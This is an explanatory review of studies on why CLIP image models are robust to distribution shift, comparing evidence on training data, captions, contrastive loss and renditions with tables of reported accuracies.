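To measure effective robustness, researchers fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on ImageNet, using many models trained on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a new model $f$ is its distance above that curve:

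$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose the curve predicts that a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet will score 63% on the shifted test, and that one with 85% will score 74%. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the shifted test has an effective robustness of 6 points. Another that scores 85% and 73% has an effective robustness of −1 point, although it is more accurate on both tests.

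Effective robustness can be misleading because it can rise when a model gets worse. Suppose the curve predicts 14% accuracy on sketches for a model with 68% on ImageNet, and 5% for a model with 34%. If a model on the curve at 68% starts guessing at random half the time, its accuracy falls to about 34% on ImageNet and 7% on sketches. It is then 2 points above the curve, so its effective robustness has risen by 2 points.

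### Testing the possible causes separately

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the prompts and the contrastive loss. The paper measures robustness to natural shifts, such as sketches, artistic renditions and household objects at odd angles, not to computer-generated corruptions like those in ImageNet-C.

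They ruled out the number of images as the explanation by citing earlier work, in which training on random subsets of a dataset changed accuracy but not effective robustness. To test the prompts, they tried more than a hundred variations on a trained CLIP model, including templates made of random words. Some variations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, an effect that mixing in random guesses also produces.

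To test the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. This let them train a CLIP model and an ordinary classifier on the same images. The table shows accuracies in per cent and includes classifiers trained on fewer images to match CLIP's lower ImageNet accuracy.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
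|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| CLIP, Flickr text | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Classifier, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| CLIP, class names as captions | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |

CLIP trained with Flickr text has no consistent advantage over the comparable classifiers, doing better on ObjectNet but worse on sketches. When trained with class names as captions, it is slightly more accurate than the full classifier on ImageNet but less accurate on all four shifted tests. The comparison does not isolate the loss perfectly, because the optimiser and the length of training also differed, but a large benefit from the loss or the captions should have been visible.

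The training distribution did affect robustness. Trained on YFCC-15M, a varied collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images, CLIP reached 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. Fang and colleagues compared it with a model that used almost no language. They pre-trained an encoder with SimCLR on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. Its effective robustness was close to CLIP's and higher than that of ImageNet models.

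Finally, Fang and colleagues tested encoders pre-trained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which showed little or no effective robustness. They call all three methods contrastive, but only SimCLRv2 uses InfoNCE. SimSiam predicts the representation of one view from another, and neither SimSiam nor SwAV uses explicit negatives. MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image and is not contrastive, had more effective robustness than these three methods, though much less than CLIP.

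The conclusion that the training distribution dominates is well supported for captions like Flickr's, but the evidence about the loss is weaker. Both successful YFCC models used contrastive pre-training, and a classifier trained from scratch on the YFCC labels was too inaccurate for a useful comparison. The test of contrastive losses without captions used only ImageNet images. If a contrastive loss makes better use of varied images than an ordinary classification loss does, these experiments would not have detected it.

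### How captions could help

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) dispute that conclusion in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. They argue that the image–text loss and detailed captions both contribute to robustness, and prove it for a simplified model.

In the model, an image and its caption are two noisy linear projections of the same list of features. With linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss, the similarity between an image with features $a$ and a text with features $b$ is approximately

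$$\sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}\,a_i\,b_j,$$

where $C_{ij}$ measures how strongly feature $i$ in images goes with feature $j$ in captions across the training pairs.

One scenario has two classes, such as cows and camels. A core feature, the animal's appearance, averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels but varies widely within each class, with a standard deviation of 1. A spurious feature, the background, is close to +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the training data, nearly all cows stand on grass and nearly all camels on sand, but in the test data the background is random.

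A supervised classifier relies mostly on the background because the background varies less than the core feature and looks more dependable. In the paper's high-dimensional setting, the classifier's test accuracy is at most two thirds overall and at most one third on animals with the wrong background. The contrastive model gives the core feature a weight of 1 plus its variance, or 2, and the background a weight of about 1. A cow on sand with a core value of 0.8 scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 for "cow", so the model classifies it correctly. With a core value of 0.3, the cow scores −0.4 and the model misclassifies it. The contrastive model's overall accuracy is at least 81%, when no model could exceed 85%, and its accuracy on animals with the wrong background is 69%.

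The variance matters because the loss pushes a photograph of one cow away from captions of other cows. The encoders can lower this part of the loss only by using features that differ between cows, which counteracts class collapse. If the captions say "cow" without describing the animal, the core feature's weight falls to 1 and accuracy on the wrong backgrounds falls to 50%. Describing how the grass varies makes no difference.

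In the other scenario, captions for images of one class describe features that help the model recognise another. If every photograph labelled "tree" shows green leaves, a classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. A photograph of a wolf with a bare tree behind it can correct this only if the caption mentions the tree. A supervised classifier receives only the label "wolf", so it learns nothing about trees from that photograph.

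Xue and colleagues prove that the contrastive model can reach 100% accuracy in such cases, but their example needs many classes. When the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the core feature, and features borrowed from other classes have a third of their usual strength, supervised accuracy is at most 60%. The contrastive guarantee then requires more than 3,584 classes. With fewer, another of their theorems limits the contrastive model's accuracy to 50%, no better than the supervised model's. Even with 10,000 classes, the captions must mention each feature outside the image's own class about 36% of the time. Captions that mention only the class work like labels and don't improve robustness.

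Experiments with handwritten digits supported the predictions about variance. The task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and 99.5% of the training images in each group had the same background colour, blue for one group and red for the other. Xue and colleagues simulated captions as pairs of numbers, one for the digit and one for the colour. The contrastive model was more robust than the supervised one when the captions gave specific information about the digit. Making that information vaguer greatly reduced this robustness, but making the colour information vaguer hardly affected it.

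They also trained models on two collections of captioned photographs, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, and tested them on six shifted versions of ImageNet. Models trained with the CLIP loss were more accurate on shifted images than supervised models with the same accuracy on unshifted images, and replacing captions with labels reduced this benefit. But these models were small networks on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, which had their own robustness or weaknesses. The CLIP models were also less accurate on unshifted images, so the two methods had roughly similar accuracy on shifted ones.

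In a separate experiment, Xue and colleagues trained the encoders from scratch and removed same-class pairs from the denominator of the CLIP loss. Robustness fell, as the cow scenario predicts. This is the most direct evidence that the loss contributes to robustness, because the images and captions stayed the same. The effect did not appear in the small networks, which Xue and colleagues attribute to those networks' limited capacity.

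### Are captions part of the data?

Like Fang and colleagues, Xue and colleagues argue that robustness depends on the training data, so the two papers disagree much less if "data" includes captions. They still disagree about captions, because Fang and colleagues count captions as a separate cause and find that they contribute almost nothing.

Fang and colleagues found little benefit from training with captions, perhaps because of the captions' quality. People write Flickr titles for friends, not to describe pictures to a computer. One photograph of a rocking chair is titled "SILENT ROCKER". The text of 94% of the ImageNet photographs contains the class name, but naming a chair gives little information about how it differs from other chairs. Xue and colleagues' theory predicts little benefit from such text.

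Still, not all of the gain can depend on detailed captions, since the YFCC model with almost no language was about as robust as CLIP. The two results are compatible if varied images provide most of the robustness and detailed captions add some more. The loss would then matter because it lets the model use information that class labels leave out. Xue and colleagues did not compare the contrastive loss with other ways of using captions, such as training a network to write them, so the extra benefit might not require it.

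### Removing images that resemble the tests

Fang and colleagues showed that the training distribution matters, but not which of its properties matter. The web contains many drawings, so a sketch may resemble images in CLIP's training data but not those in ImageNet. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) found that LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

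Researchers started from a version of LAION with about 200 million images and added ImageNet's training images. They then removed every image that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was, measuring closeness by the cosine similarity of representations from an existing CLIP model. This removed 8.3 million images. A new CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2% before the removal. ImageNet models with the same ordinary accuracy would score only about 14%. Effective robustness, the gap between CLIP's score and theirs, therefore fell from about 36 points to 31, so the closest matches explained about a seventh of it.

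The pruning removed sketches of dogs that resembled those in the test, but left many other drawings. A year later, some of the same researchers labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions such as drawings, paintings and cartoons (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the earlier study's most heavily pruned dataset, or more than 11 million images.

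They then built a dataset of 57 million natural images and trained CLIP on it from scratch. The table compares this dataset with others of the same size, using test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong type.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
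| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on the random sample, but slightly more accurate on natural images. This held for training sets from 4 to 57 million images. Much of the apparent generalisation to sketches and paintings therefore came from having sketches and paintings in the training data.

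The training distribution still matters most, as found in 2022, but this result shows that for renditions much of its effect comes from including the test domain. By the definitions in this literature, CLIP's high score on sketches therefore does not count as domain generalisation, and explaining it does not require a special invariance from the loss. But renditions in the training set cannot explain CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them), because the model trained only on natural images kept all of it.

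### Learning about sketches from other styles

The natural-only dataset removed all kinds of rendition together, so it could not show whether paintings help with sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled each style separately. They combined mostly natural images with clip art, paintings, sketches, infographics and quick doodles from DomainNet, keeping the datasets at comparable sizes. The sketch test used the same classes throughout:

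| Training images | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% |
| Natural images and all styles except sketches | 30.1% |
| All styles, with sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| All styles, with sketches of classes that are not answer options | 36.9% |
| All styles, with sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles to the training data closes about 43% of the gap between training on natural images alone and training on sketches of the tested classes. CLIP can therefore partly generalise to a style it has never seen.

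Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes slightly lowered accuracy. Those classes were possible answers in the test, so the model may have learned that any sketch belongs to one of them. Zaidi and colleagues found the same kind of mistake when only a few people's faces appeared blurred in training. Adding sketches of classes that were not possible answers avoided the problem and closed about 70% of the gap. This may be why removing the closest matches from LAION hurt performance so little, since the model could still learn the style from drawings of other objects.

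The doodles are another case in which greater invariance did not improve robustness. When half the captions named the style, CLIP placed doodles in a separate region of the representation. It recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% from other classes. Kempf and colleagues then removed the style from every caption. The doodles moved much closer to images in other styles, but accuracy on classes it had not seen as doodles was still only 0.7%. Earlier layers still processed doodles differently, with fewer shared features and important neurons. Kempf and colleagues argue that generalisation requires this sharing within the network, and that similar final representations are not enough.

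### The same images with different training

Recent encoders trained without captions have also become more robust. *DINOv3* (2025) reports gains over its predecessor, DINOv2, of 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. Captions are evidently not necessary for high accuracy on these tests, but the two models differ in too many ways to identify what caused the gains.

*CLIMP* (2026) replaces CLIP's usual transformer image encoder with Mamba, a design that processes an image as a sequence. Its best version averaged 35.2% accuracy on five shifted ImageNet tests, 2 points above the best transformer in the comparison. On ImageNet-O, it also beat a CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times larger, which the paper presents as evidence that architecture can outweigh data scale. These results are raw accuracies, not measures of effective robustness. The result does not contradict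 Fang and colleagues, who attribute robustness to the data's distribution, not its size.

Comparisons on the same images are more informative. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same 10 million images, with captions for CLIP only. Linear probes gave these accuracies:

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Car models |
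|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.8% | 53.0% | 90.7% | 82.8% | 74.7% |
| DINO | 66.4% | 53.5% | 92.1% | 86.0% | 54.1% |

Both lose about 13 points on ImageNetV2, and DINO loses slightly less on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10. Captions helped greatly in telling car models apart but did not improve robustness. This result agrees with the 2022 finding, although both shifts are mild. The comparison is a poor test of Xue and colleagues' theory, which applies to zero-shot classification. They argue that training a linear classifier on labels brings back the weaknesses of supervised learning.

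Other comparisons suggest that the training method does matter. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested models under gradually increasing changes to images. With the same architecture and training data, self-supervised pre-training followed by fine-tuning gave better robustness than supervised training, and it helped more than adding supervised data. Of the three self-supervised methods, MAE, DINO and MoCo-V3, only MoCo-V3 is strictly contrastive. The advantage therefore seems to come from pre-training without labels in general rather than specifically from pushing negatives apart.

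Kempf and colleagues also trained supervised classifiers on their mixtures of styles. More varied training data improved the effective robustness of both the classifiers and CLIP, but CLIP's stayed consistently higher. This conflicts with the 2022 claim that language and the loss add almost nothing. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may explain CLIP's advantage, but they did not vary caption detail in this comparison. The captions for the DomainNet images were templates such as "a sketch of a cat", so any rich detail had to come from the other images' captions.
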